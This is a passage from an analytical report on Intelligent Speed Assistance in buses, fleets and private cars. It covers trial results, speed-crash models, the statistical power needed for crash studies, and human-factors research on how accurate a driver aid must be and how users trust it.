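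Transport for London's *Intelligent Speed Assistance on London Buses* (2016) reports that the time buses spent above the limit in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other, reductions of 94% and 81%. In 30 mph zones it fell from 0.5–3.3% to 0–1.1%. As in New York, the remaining speeding was mostly downhill, because the device did not brake.

These reductions are larger than New York's, and they cover all speeding, not just severe speeding. The main reason is surely that London set the threshold at the speed limit. The trial compared the buses with their own earlier speeds, and TfL had chosen the routes partly because their buses often broke the limit, so some of the improvement might have happened without the system. But a route's speeding depends on its roads and timetable, which change little from month to month, and chance is unlikely to explain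 a fall from 15% to 1%.

Even so, average bus speed fell only a little in the trial, according to *Bus Safety Standard (BSS) Benefits Realisation Analysis*, a study for TfL by Smith, Pallikarides and colleagues (2026). Before ISA, buses had often gone slightly over the limit for short periods. If ISA holds a bus to 20 mph when it would otherwise have done 22 for half a minute, it prevents half a minute of speeding but barely changes the bus's average speed over the journey. Any estimate of the safety benefit has to start from how much slower the vehicles went, as well as how often they broke the limit.

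The trial also slowed some of the traffic around the buses. Smith and colleagues report that a smaller proportion of the surrounding vehicles broke the limit in 20 mph zones, but that the effect was negligible in 30 mph zones. TfL picked routes where cars had few chances to overtake, which probably made the effect larger than it would be on wider roads.

TfL then required ISA on new buses and retrofitted it to many older ones. *ISA in the TfL's vehicle support fleet and Buses* (Pickford Phimmai, 2025) reports a reduction of "up to 95%" in excess speed incidents on buses with ISA, which is the best case, not the average. It also reports that such incidents fell by 25% between 2024 and 2025 across the whole bus network, including buses that did not yet have ISA.

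TfL's support fleet is a closer match for ordinary cars. It consists of about 900 cars, vans and lorries that staff use to maintain the network, and from 2021 TfL fitted intervening ISA to around 360 of them. Speeding fell by 62%. Yahoodik and colleagues, citing TfL's evaluation, report that speeding events per 1,000 miles fell by 60% in 20 mph zones, 72% in 50 mph zones and 89% in 60 mph zones. Any recorded time over the limit counted as an event, however short, so a two-minute burst of speeding that ISA cut to three seconds would still count as one event. These figures may therefore understate how much ISA reduced the time spent speeding.

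As in New York, the percentage reduction was greatest on the fastest roads. The London trial is an apparent exception. Lupson reports that ISA was more effective in 20 mph zones than in 30 mph zones, but the buses had hardly been speeding in the 30 mph zones, so there was little speeding to reduce.

### Warning drivers or restraining them

Neither New York nor London compared its intervening system with an advisory one. Researchers have also tested ISA in Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands and at least half a dozen other European countries, and the wider literature covers all the main types of system. Tate, Frith and colleagues (2024) reviewed research published since 2013 for New Zealand's transport agency in *The potential for intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) to assist with road safety*. They concluded that systems that always limit the car's speed reduce speeds more than those that leave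 the choice to the driver, but that drivers prefer the less restrictive kinds. They also found that enough drivers comply with advisory ISA to make a useful difference.

Advisory and intervening ISA differ most in their effect on drivers who speed on purpose. A chime is enough to slow a driver who has drifted up to 57 km/h in a 50 km/h zone without noticing. A driver who is late for work and knowingly doing 60 can ignore the chime, which soon stops. An intervening system would hold him at 50 unless he pressed the accelerator harder to override it. Advisory ISA can therefore correct a lot of mild, accidental speeding while barely slowing the fastest drivers.

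Tate and colleagues found that adding rewards for keeping to the limit to advisory ISA worked better with drivers who already tended to comply. Repeat offenders improved when ISA was combined with rewards and served as a means of control.

A system's effect also depends on how much drivers speed without it. Tate and colleagues think this may be one reason earlier New Zealand road studies estimated low benefits from ISA. Many rural roads there had a limit of 100 km/h, and drivers may not often have been able to exceed it.

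A warning could have an advantage over a restraint if it teaches drivers to notice their speed, because they might then keep driving more slowly after the system is removed. The New York study of intervening ISA did not include a period after removal, but its drivers would probably return to their old speeds if DCAS took the device out. Had it taught them to slow down, they would probably have cut their milder speeding as well. They did not, and drove as before until the device intervened.

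### From city fleets to private cars

Drivers who volunteer to test a speed-limiting device are probably more careful than average, so a volunteer trial may miss the people who cause most of the danger. The DCAS and TfL fleet trials avoided this common weakness of road safety research by putting ISA in working vehicles, so whoever drove them had to use it.

Fleet drivers know that their employer is watching. In Tate and colleagues' interviews with ISA users, sending data to the workplace affected people's driving more than ISA did in their own cars. But DCAS tracks its whole fleet live, including the control vehicles, so monitoring alone cannot explain why only the ISA vehicles improved. Training or a leaflet about the new device might have made drivers more cautious, but then their milder speeding should have fallen too. Monitoring probably has more effect on how much drivers speed before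 they get ISA. In New York, drivers sped severely only 3% of the time when they had the opportunity, and unmonitored people in their own cars may well do so more often.

Follow-up lasted only 60 days in the main New York study and 30 days for the habitual speeders. This is a minor problem for a device that drivers cannot switch off. They may find the override button more useful over time, but they cannot learn to ignore an accelerator that does not respond. However, drivers can get used to a chime or tire of it, and two months could be too short to see that.

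The biggest difference between these fleets and European cars is that European drivers can switch ISA off. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of drivers do four fifths of all severe speeding, and that these drivers switch it off. If the system cuts severe speeding by 64% among everyone else, the total falls by only 13%, because the system affects only a fifth of the severe speeding. If the same number of drivers switched it off at random, the total would fall by 51%. The New York result is consistent with both outcomes, because no driver there could switch the system off.

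The European rules are stricter than New York's in that they allow no 11 mph margin. European ISA can therefore act on mild speeding, which the New York device did not limit and which took up nearly half of drivers' time in free-flowing traffic there. A driver who leaves speed control on and rarely overrides it with the accelerator might cut their speeding by as much as the London buses did.

Researchers could use the staggered start of the EU law to measure ISA's effect in private cars. Existing models could be sold without ISA for two years longer than new ones, so some of them have nearly identical cars on the road from just before and just after ISA became mandatory. Researchers could compare how fast the owners of these cars drive on the same roads. They would have to include every car built with ISA, even those whose owners switch it off each morning, because a comparison limited to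 drivers who keep it on would repeat the New York result without showing how much ISA reduces speeding in Europe.

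## How much harm does a fall in speeding prevent?

If the mean speed on a road falls by 5%, from 50 to 47.5 km/h, the standard models predict roughly 12 to 19% fewer fatal crashes. Researchers built those models mostly from data on changes in speed limits and enforcement, which don't slow traffic in quite the same way as ISA. There is little direct evidence on crashes in vehicles with ISA, and most of it is trucking companies' own estimates.

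### Why a few km/h matter

A faster car travels further before the driver reacts and while braking. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, the car stops in about 28 metres, covering half of that before the brakes come on. From 60 km/h, it needs about 37 metres. If a child steps out 28 metres ahead, the car doing 50 km/h just stops in time, while the car doing 60 km/h hits the child at about 40 km/h.

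Higher speed also makes a crash more severe. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 60 km/h carries 44% more energy than the same car at 50 km/h. *Using Speed-Crash Models Appropriately* (Frith and Tate, 2024) cites Australian guidance on the highest impact speeds at which people can avoid death or serious injury. These speeds are 20 to 30 km/h for a pedestrian, 50 km/h when one car hits another from the side, and 70 km/h in a head-on crash between cars of equal mass.

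### The power model

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson turned this into a simple formula, which he tested on Swedish roads where the speed limit had changed. He set it out in full in his 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*:

crashes after / crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)ᵏ

Nilsson used physics to propose an exponent k of 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 4 for fatal crashes. If the mean speed falls from 50 to 47.5 km/h, the ratio of speeds is 0.95. Raising this to the fourth power gives 0.815, so fatal crashes fall by 18.5%. With an exponent of 2, injury crashes fall by about 10%.

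Later estimates vary by road type. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) gives exponents based on 526 estimates from 115 studies. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Crashes | Urban roads | Rural roads and motorways | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 2.6 (0.3 to 4.9) | 4.1 (2.9 to 5.3) | 3.5 (2.4 to 4.6) |
| Serious injury | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 2.6 (−2.7 to 7.9) | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) |
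| Slight injury | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 1.1 (0.0 to 2.2) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) |
| All injury crashes | 1.2 (0.7 to 1.7) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.3) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) |

With the urban exponent of 2.6, the same 5% fall in speed prevents 12.5% of fatal crashes instead of 18.5%. The interval around that exponent is wide, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5% to 22%. An urban forecast that gives only the central figure therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

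In a newer analysis, *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) used only studies with data from after 2000 and found a stronger effect. Their exponents were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes, so a 5% fall in speed prevents 25% of deaths and 18% of injury crashes. Elvik and colleagues suggest that better brakes and stability control may have made speed matter more, because a modern car might narrowly avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55.

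That is plausible, but the new exponents rest on only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. They come from grouping the studies by initial speed and fitting a curve through the groups, while a weighted average of the individual estimates gives lower exponents of 4.4 for deaths and 2.4 for injury crashes. For injury crashes in particular, 3.9 looks more like an upper estimate than a safe default.

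### The exponential alternative

The power model has an odd implication, which Elvik points out. It predicts the same percentage fall in fatal crashes when traffic slows from 100 to 75 km/h as when it slows from 20 to 15, although crashes at 20 km/h rarely kill anyone. An exponential model avoids this by using the difference in speed instead of the ratio:

crashes after / crashes before = exp(β × (speed after − speed before))

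Elvik and colleagues put β at 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes, with speed in km/h. A fall of 2.5 km/h then prevents 18% of deaths and 14% of injury crashes, whatever the starting speed. With an exponent of 4, the power model predicts almost the same reduction in deaths from a starting speed of 50 km/h, but only about 10% from 100 km/h.

Both formulas fit the data well, but they describe averages over a lot of traffic. *Potensmodellen*, a Swedish validation of the power model, looked at single stretches of road where mean speed had fallen and found that crashes or injuries rose in about half the cases. A single stretch has so few crashes that chance can easily outweigh the effect of speed. A city that fits ISA to a few hundred vehicles would have the same problem.

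### Slowing the fastest drivers

Both models use mean speed as their input, but ISA mostly slows drivers who are over the limit. On the London buses, for example, speeding nearly disappeared while average speed barely changed, so a model based on mean speed would predict very little reduction in harm.

Elvik (2019), in *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, divides drivers into twelve speed bands and applies the exponential model to each. On Norwegian roads with an 80 km/h limit, the mean speed was 76.1 km/h. By his figures, the fastest sixth of drivers account for about a third of the deaths. In one of his examples, the fastest drivers slow down by 10 km/h and those well below the mean don't slow down. The mean falls by 2.3 km/h, which by itself predicts 17% fewer deaths, but adding up the results for each band predicts 29% fewer.

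Some real crash data support this. Elvik cites an evaluation of Norwegian cameras that measure a car's average speed between two points. Based on the change in mean speed, deaths and serious injuries were expected to fall by 33%, but the evaluation found a 49% fall. Speeds were known for only some of the sites, so part of the difference may have another cause.

Elvik's speed bands allow a rough estimate of the effect of ISA, which he did not model. If a perfect intervening system kept every driver on that Norwegian road to 80 km/h or less, the mean speed would fall by only 1.4 km/h. That change in the mean predicts about 10% fewer deaths, while calculating from the bands gives 18%. More than half of the 18% reduction would come from drivers who had been travelling at between 83 and 90 km/h. Drivers above 90 km/h run a higher risk, but there are far fewer of them.

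A tolerance above the limit would therefore greatly reduce the benefit. If the system let drivers go 10 km/h over, the estimated gain would shrink from 18% to about 2%. With New York's margin of 18 km/h, it would vanish, because almost nobody on that road drove faster than 98 km/h. New York's drivers did exceed the margin, so the device could reduce severe speeding there, but its 64% cut in severe speeding does not imply a similar cut in crashes. Doecke, Kloeden and McLean (2011), in *Casualty crash reductions from reducing various levels of speeding*, also found that, among vehicles up to 20 km/h over the limit, slowing those just above it would almost always prevent the most casualty crashes.

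The band-by-band method probably overstates the benefit somewhat. When Sweden cut the limit on some motorways from 110 to 90 km/h in 1979, the mean speed fell from 107.5 to 95 km/h, and the spread of speeds (standard deviation) fell from 14 to 10.5 km/h. Nilsson used changes like this to build his model, so the usual exponents already include some of the benefit of slowing the fastest drivers. Applying similar figures to each band counts part of that benefit twice.

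### The risk to an individual driver

Kloeden and colleagues estimated more directly how much likelier a driver is to crash when going faster than other drivers. They reconstructed the speeds of cars that had crashed in South Australia and compared them with the speeds of cars that had not. In Adelaide, the risk of a crash that sent someone to hospital doubled with every 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit. On rural roads, the risk was twice as high at 10 km/h above the average speed and nearly six times as high at 20 km/h above it.

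Curves this steep make ISA look extremely effective. Frith and Tate reproduce Swedish estimates for ISA with an accelerator that pushes back:

| Crashes | Power model | Individual-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | −13% | −59% and −77% |
| Crashes causing death or serious injury | −25% | −71% |

The models' estimates differ this much for the same change in speeds. Where researchers could compare predictions with actual crashes, mainly after speed cameras were introduced, the power model was fairly close, but the individual models predicted far too large a fall in crashes.

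One reason may be that fast drivers differ from slow ones in other ways. Ezra Hauer criticised the Australian studies for not controlling for driver characteristics. Someone who drives at 80 km/h in a 60 zone may also be impatient and follow too closely, and ISA would change only the speed. There are also few data at high speeds. In the Adelaide study, Kloeden's team had 29 crashed cars and 205 comparison cars at 60 km/h, but only nine crashed cars and two comparison cars at 80. Those ratios make 80 km/h about 32 times as risky as 60, but the figure would have halved if the team had happened to measure two more comparison cars at 80.

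Elvik and colleagues re-analysed the data, measuring risk as the share of cars at each speed that had crashed. In the Adelaide data, the risk then doubles about every 10 km/h instead of every 5. Across three Australian studies it doubles about every 15 km/h, which is close to what studies of mean speed show. Elvik relies on this agreement when he applies the exponential model to separate bands of drivers. But the share depends on how many comparison cars the researchers chose to measure, and it can never exceed 100%, so this method probably makes the curve too flat. *Hastighetsspridning och trafiksäkerhet*, a report on speed differences and safety by VTI, the Swedish road research institute, concluded that the curve's real shape was still considerably uncertain.

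Tate and colleagues used Kloeden's curve to estimate the benefits of advisory ISA in New Zealand because ISA changes the shape of the speed distribution. That reason is sound, but Frith and Tate, who both worked on that review, warn elsewhere that such curves overestimate crash reductions. A cautious forecast for ISA would start from the mean-speed models and allow for a somewhat larger effect, but one well below 70%.

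Studies of individual crash risk give little support to some drivers' objection that keeping to the limit is dangerous when everyone around them is speeding. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, a summary by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that driving slower than average does not raise a driver's crash risk. Older studies often found that it did, but they included cars that were moving slowly because they were manoeuvring.

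### Crashes in vehicles with ISA

The most widely quoted crash figure for ISA is one fleet's estimate that preventable collisions fell by about 30% after installation. It appears in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, a study by Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues that the Volpe Center prepared for IIHS in March 2026. The study gathered the experiences of 13 fleets and six other stakeholders, including device makers and an insurance firm. Only eight of the fleets, including the one that gave the estimate, had used intervening ISA.

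This is weak evidence. The study gives no number of collisions and no control group for that fleet, so a milder winter or new training could account for some of the fall. The fleets had volunteered to talk, and a company whose crashes had not fallen had less reason to come forward. Chance could also explain a lot of the fall. A drop from 40 collisions to 28, for example, is a 30% reduction, but a difference that large would occur roughly one time in six even if the device did nothing. Yahoodik and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their interviews and called for a quantitative comparison of fleets before and after ISA, but the IIHS press release, *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026), dropped the word "estimated" and presented the 30% as a reduction that had happened.

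Trucknews' *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist* reports that Western Express, an American trucking company, began testing ISA on 100 trucks in 2019 and, by its own figures, then achieved 56% more miles per accident, equivalent to 36% fewer accidents per mile. But the company had also added collision-mitigation technology, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from ISA.

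Insurers are well placed to do better because they know which cars they cover and which ones crash. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study that compared insurance claims for Mazdas with different bundles of driver aids. A search found no similar study of ISA using claims or police records from 2025 or 2026. None of the fleets in the Volpe study had received a premium discount for installing ISA, although at least three reported stable or lower insurance costs.

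### How large a crash study would have to be

Suppose researchers compare two groups of vehicles that drive the same distance, one with ISA and one without. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If ISA multiplies crashes by r, the number of crashes they need in the group without it is approximately

7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

| True reduction in crashes | Crashes needed without ISA | Crashes expected with ISA |
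|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 105 |
| 18.5% | 415 | 338 |
| 6% | 4,270 | 4,015 |

The 18.5% comes from the earlier example for fatal crashes, and the 6% is the prediction for all injury crashes using the urban exponent of 1.2. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) puts the 2025 American death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, if each fatal crash kills one person, each group would have to drive about 38 billion miles to have 415 fatal crashes. That is a year's driving for about three million cars at 12,000 miles per car. New York's main evaluation covered 191,000 miles with ISA working, over which about 0.002 deaths would be expected.

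If half the drivers in the ISA group switched the system off and the effect fell from 18.5% to about 9%, the study would need more than four times as many crashes to detect it. Only a national or EU-wide study that linked police records to vehicle registrations could include that many fatal crashes.

A study of ordinary collisions in truck fleets is much more practical. To confirm a 30% reduction, a group of carriers would need to record about 150 collisions in trucks without ISA and compare them with the collisions over the same mileage in trucks with it. Large carriers already record their collisions and mileage, so they could run this study by fitting ISA to a randomly chosen half of their trucks first.

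## When does an aid that makes mistakes still reduce harm?

An aid that makes mistakes still reduces harm if it prevents more harm when it is right than its errors and its users' adaptation cause. A speed assistance system that is right only half the time may prevent as much harm as it causes if a wrong speed limit does little damage, but it may need to be right about four times in five if a wrong limit makes the car brake on a fast road. Researchers often cite a general threshold of 70% from laboratory experiments, but there is little evidence for it.

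### A model of the net effect

A short formula can express the net safety effect of ISA or a similar aid. The formula and the example values are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

reduction in harm = u × (a × b − (1 − a) × c − d)

- a is the accuracy, meaning the share of driving in which the aid has the right limit.
- b is the proportion of harm the aid prevents while it is right.
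- c is the proportion of harm it adds while it is wrong.
- d is the proportion of harm that adaptation adds, whether the aid is right or wrong.
- u is the share of driving with the aid in use.

Suppose a region has 1,000 serious road injuries a year, and ISA has the right speed limit for 90% of driving. Suppose also that it cuts injuries by 20% where the limit is right and raises them by 10% where it is wrong. The 20% matches Jost's estimate of how much intervening ISA could cut road deaths. Correct limits then prevent 180 injuries and wrong limits cause 10. If drivers also pay less attention to the road because they have ISA, and this raises injuries by 5%, that adds another 50. Overall, there are 120 fewer injuries if every driver keeps ISA on all the time, and 60 fewer if they use it for half their driving.

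At the break-even accuracy, the terms in brackets add up to zero. Solving for a gives:

break-even accuracy = (c + d) / (b + c)

| Type of aid | b | c | d | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors do little harm, no adaptation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 33% |
| Errors do little harm, some adaptation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Errors do serious harm, some adaptation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 79% |
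| Weak aid, nearly harmless errors, some adaptation | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 88% |

The weak aid in the last row may be the closest to advisory ISA. A mistaken chime does almost no direct harm, but chimes prevent much less harm than a stronger aid would, so a little adaptation can cancel most of the benefit. If d is as large as b, even a perfect aid has no net benefit, so better cameras and maps would not help. The size of d therefore matters at least as much as the error rate, and researchers can measure it only by studying how drivers behave.

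Breaking even is a low bar, and improving accuracy beyond it reduces harm further. Raising accuracy from 80 to 90% adds 3 percentage points to the reduction in harm when c is 0.10 and 7 points when c is 0.50, so accuracy matters most in systems whose errors are dangerous.

The break-even formula does not include the share of driving done with the aid on. Switching ISA off reduces the benefit but can't turn it into a harm, provided drivers then drive as they did before they had the aid. That may not be true of drivers who have lost the habit of reading signs.

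The model also treats every kilometre as equally dangerous, so it could give the wrong answer for a system that makes most of its errors where the risk is high. The MG in Thatcham's tests was right for 91% of the distance but at only 74% of limit changes. With b at 0.20, c at 0.50 and d at 0.05, accuracy of 91% reduces harm by about 9%, while 74% increases it by 3%. The MG's risk-weighted accuracy could be above 91% if its errors fell mostly on very safe roads, or below 74% if they fell mostly on very dangerous ones.

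### Why a miss usually costs less than a wrong intervention

A car without ISA never warns its driver about speed, so a driver who watches for signs anyway is no worse off when ISA misses a 50 km/h sign at roadworks. The model already accounts for the lost benefit, because b applies only where the aid is right. A wrong intervention, however, can create a new hazard, as when a car on a motorway slows sharply for a limit that applies to the road next to it.

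A miss adds harm once the driver relies on the aid. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) tested 65 engineering students on a simple flight simulation. The students had to keep a cursor on a target, manage the fuel and watch four engine gauges for faults. Four groups had an alarm that missed between one and five of every 16 faults and never gave a false alarm. A fifth group had no alarm and found 73% of the faults.

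In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey also counted how many of the faults missed by the alarm were caught by the students. With the least reliable alarm, students caught 75% of them, about as many as they would have found with no alarm, so relying on it did not leave more of these faults undetected. With the most reliable alarm, students caught only 51%, apparently because they had begun checking the gauges less carefully.

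Students and the most reliable alarm together still found more of the faults (96%) than students and the least reliable one (91%), because the alarm missed far fewer. The fall in the share of misses that students caught, from 75 to 51%, was not statistically significant, and the lower figure comes from 39 missed faults among 13 students. The result still illustrates why a rise in overreliance need not cancel out the benefit of better accuracy.

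ISA can miss a needed intervention or make a wrong one, so c is the average harm added across both kinds of error. If four errors in five are misses that add no harm and the fifth is a wrong intervention that adds 50% to the harm, c is 0.10 and the break-even accuracy is 50%. If every error is a wrong intervention, c is 0.50 and the break-even accuracy is 79%. Drivers can override speed control by pressing harder on the accelerator, and the EU limits how hard ISA may brake, both of which keep c down.

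When the camera and the map disagree, the system has to choose between them. A car that acts on the higher limit will miss more speeding but will rarely slow down without reason. That may be the better choice on a fast road if the system intervenes. The case for the higher limit is weaker for a chime, since a false warning does little direct harm, and weaker still outside a school, where missing a low limit could lead to a death. The EU's approval test counts a kilometre with too high a limit the same as one with too low a limit, so it gives manufacturers no reason to weigh these risks.

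### How accuracy affects use

Frequent errors make people stop using an aid, so u, the share of driving with the aid on, depends on a, its accuracy. If b is 0.20, c is 0.10 and d is 0.05, raising accuracy from 80 to 95% increases the reduction in harm while the aid is on from 9 to 13.5%. If drivers also keep the aid on for 80% of their driving instead of 40%, the overall reduction triples, from 3.6 to 10.8%. In this example, better accuracy reduces harm more by encouraging drivers to leave the aid on than by giving them correct limits more often.

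People seem to respond to the consequences of errors as well as their number. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automation system, notes that operators are more likely to give up on automation when a wrong decision causes further problems while they are already overloaded. A driver whose car loses power halfway through overtaking is in a similar position. The analysis also notes that operators sometimes value even unreliable automation if they can't manage the task by hand. Few drivers would feel unable to keep to a speed limit without help, so they probably tolerate fewer errors.

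Some users ignore an aid completely instead of using it a little less. Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which just under 10% of participants took an all-or-nothing approach, ignoring alarms that were right 25% of the time and obeying alarms that were right 75% of the time. In later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants who could not check the alarms ignored nearly all of them only when half or fewer were right. Most of this extreme behaviour disappeared when participants could check the alarms.

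Drivers can check a warning against a speed-limit sign only if they have just seen the sign. The experiments suggest that drivers who read the signs would keep using a fairly inaccurate system selectively, obeying some warnings and dismissing others. But ignoring an alarm takes no effort in a laboratory, while in a car the driver still has to listen to it. Having to judge each warning makes turning the system off more attractive.

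### How often a warning is right

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare, but most of its warnings can be right if that thing is common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of checks without one. If 400 of 1,000 checks involve a fault, the detector gives 360 correct warnings and 30 false ones, so 92% of its warnings are right.

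If a fault is present in only 0.1% of checks (its base rate), 100,000 checks include 100 faults, and the detector correctly warns of 90 of them. It also gives 4,995 false warnings in the 99,900 checks without a fault. Fewer than 2% of the warnings are now correct, although the detector has not changed.

| Base rate | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 40% | 92% |
| 5% | 49% |
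| 0.1% | 1.8% |

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. It concluded that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings would come before a real one, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. If a collision were imminent in 0.1% of the situations a detector assessed, and it caught 90% of those, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half its warnings to be right. Imminent collisions are much rarer than that in ordinary driving.

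Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite an American field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision-warning system switched on. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, and a little under half were false alarms. Most of the others can't have prevented a crash either, since 66 drivers would not have been about to crash more than 200 times in that distance. The drivers presumably already had those situations under control.

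ISA has a much easier task because speeding is common. The European Commission reports that in many countries, compliance with the speed limit on city roads is below 50%. If drivers were speeding half the time, 95% of the warnings from the detector in the example would be correct. A speed warning can therefore be worth heeding even if the technology is mediocre, whereas a collision warning with the same error rates would be nearly useless as information. The collision warning might still be worth having if a false alarm does almost no harm and the driver keeps responding, because preventing one crash could outweigh dozens of needless beeps.

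How often people speed also differs between drivers. About half the warnings would be wrong for someone who speeds 5% of the time, and all of them would be wrong for someone who never speeds. The most law-abiding drivers therefore have the most reason to turn ISA off, but little is lost when they do because they rarely speed.

The calculation treats errors as random, but ISA's errors often come from a particular sign or map entry, so a commuter may get the same false warning at the same junction every morning. That driver's warnings could be wrong far more often than average. But the driver can also learn to dismiss the warning at that junction and trust the system elsewhere.

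### The 70% threshold

In 2007, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. They concluded that an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it if it responded correctly in fewer than about 70% of cases, counting cases both with and without a fault to detect.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached this figure. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one as positive if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, negative if they did significantly worse, and zero if there was no significant difference. A straight line fitted through the scores crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%.

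That scoring ignores the size of each effect, so a large benefit in a small experiment can score zero, while a tiny but statistically significant one scores the same as a huge one. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. In their fit, the benefit fell to zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval was 39 to 72%, so the result is only weak support for the earlier estimate. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

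The bigger problem is that people did worse with an aid than without it in only two of the 12 studies, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing point to estimate. In one visual search experiment, an aid with 67% reliability greatly improved performance, while in one of the two flying studies some aids with 60% reliability made it much worse. The task and the kind of error probably explain this difference more than the seven-point gap in reliability does.

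Onnasch and colleagues designed their flight simulation partly to test the 70% figure, and gave their least reliable group an alarm that caught 68.75% of faults. These students still found far more faults than the group without an alarm, but they looked at the gauges about as much as that group did. Their tracking got worse over the half-hour while the other groups' tracking improved, and by the end all the groups were tracking about equally well. The alarm therefore no longer saved them effort, but it left them no worse off than having no alarm.

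In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time (no better than chance), and with no aid. The 50% aid slowed the students down but did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so they were evidently able to disregard most of its advice. In a second experiment, which mixed the aids at random, the 82% aid improved accuracy on difficult shapes and made no difference on easy ones. An aid may add little where people already do well, which in the model means a small b and a higher break-even point.

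In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Schuler found that people followed alarms more readily the more often those alarms were right. When around 70% of alarms were right, people switched from mostly checking an alarm before acting to mostly following it without checking. They made the same switch for the absence of an alarm at around 60%. These figures describe when people choose to trust an aid, which may not be the point at which trusting it makes them safer.

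The 70% figure can't serve as a pass mark for ISA, partly because measured reliability depends on which cases are counted. The FAA wanted to know whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on their main screens. Rein and colleagues found that the tool exceeded the 65% threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no warning, but fell short if they counted none of those pairs. ISA's accuracy likewise depends on whether the test counts distance driven or changes in the speed limit. The experiments behind the 70% figure also measured outcomes such as error rates and response times, which no formula converts into road injuries.

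### How misses and false alarms affect trust

Two aids with the same reliability can have very different effects on their users. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for faults. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time. One aid detected every fault but gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

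False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students with no aid took 0.8 seconds to respond to a fault, those whose aid missed faults took 0.9 seconds, and those whose aid gave false alarms took 1.9 seconds. The false-alarm group also detected faults less accurately than students with no aid, while the accuracy of the group with misses did not differ significantly from that of unaided students. Students failed to report only 5% of the faults that the aid missed.

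In this research, compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means feeling free to look away when there is none. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, since students who had them kept watching the gauge even when the aid was quiet. Checking the gauge took time away from the joystick, and with the two flawed aids taken together, students tracked the target worse than with no aid. A miss can therefore worsen performance even when the user catches it.

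The groups were small, with about eight students each, and no manufacturer would sell a system that gave a false alarm in 80% of normal situations. Other studies do not always find false alarms worse than misses. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which participants were more sensitive to misses. Compliance with alarms fell by about 25% when the share of alarms that were correct dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by the same amount when the share of quiet periods that were safe dropped only from 98% to 93%. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated target recognition system, found that trust was no lower with a high false-alarm rate than with a low one when overall reliability was the same.

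Whether users can understand an error may explain some of this disagreement. Lees and Lee put 64 drivers in a simulator and gave some of them collision warnings that were right only 29% of the time. One group got the unnecessary warnings in situations that might have become dangerous, such as when a car ahead was parking. Another group got them at random. The random warnings reduced drivers' trust and their likelihood of responding to later warnings, while the understandable ones increased both, even though the two systems were equally inaccurate.

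Better explanations may have a similar effect. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people used unreliable advice less accurately than reliable advice when the display explained the advice moderately well. With a fuller explanation, how often they accepted correct advice no longer differed significantly between the two.

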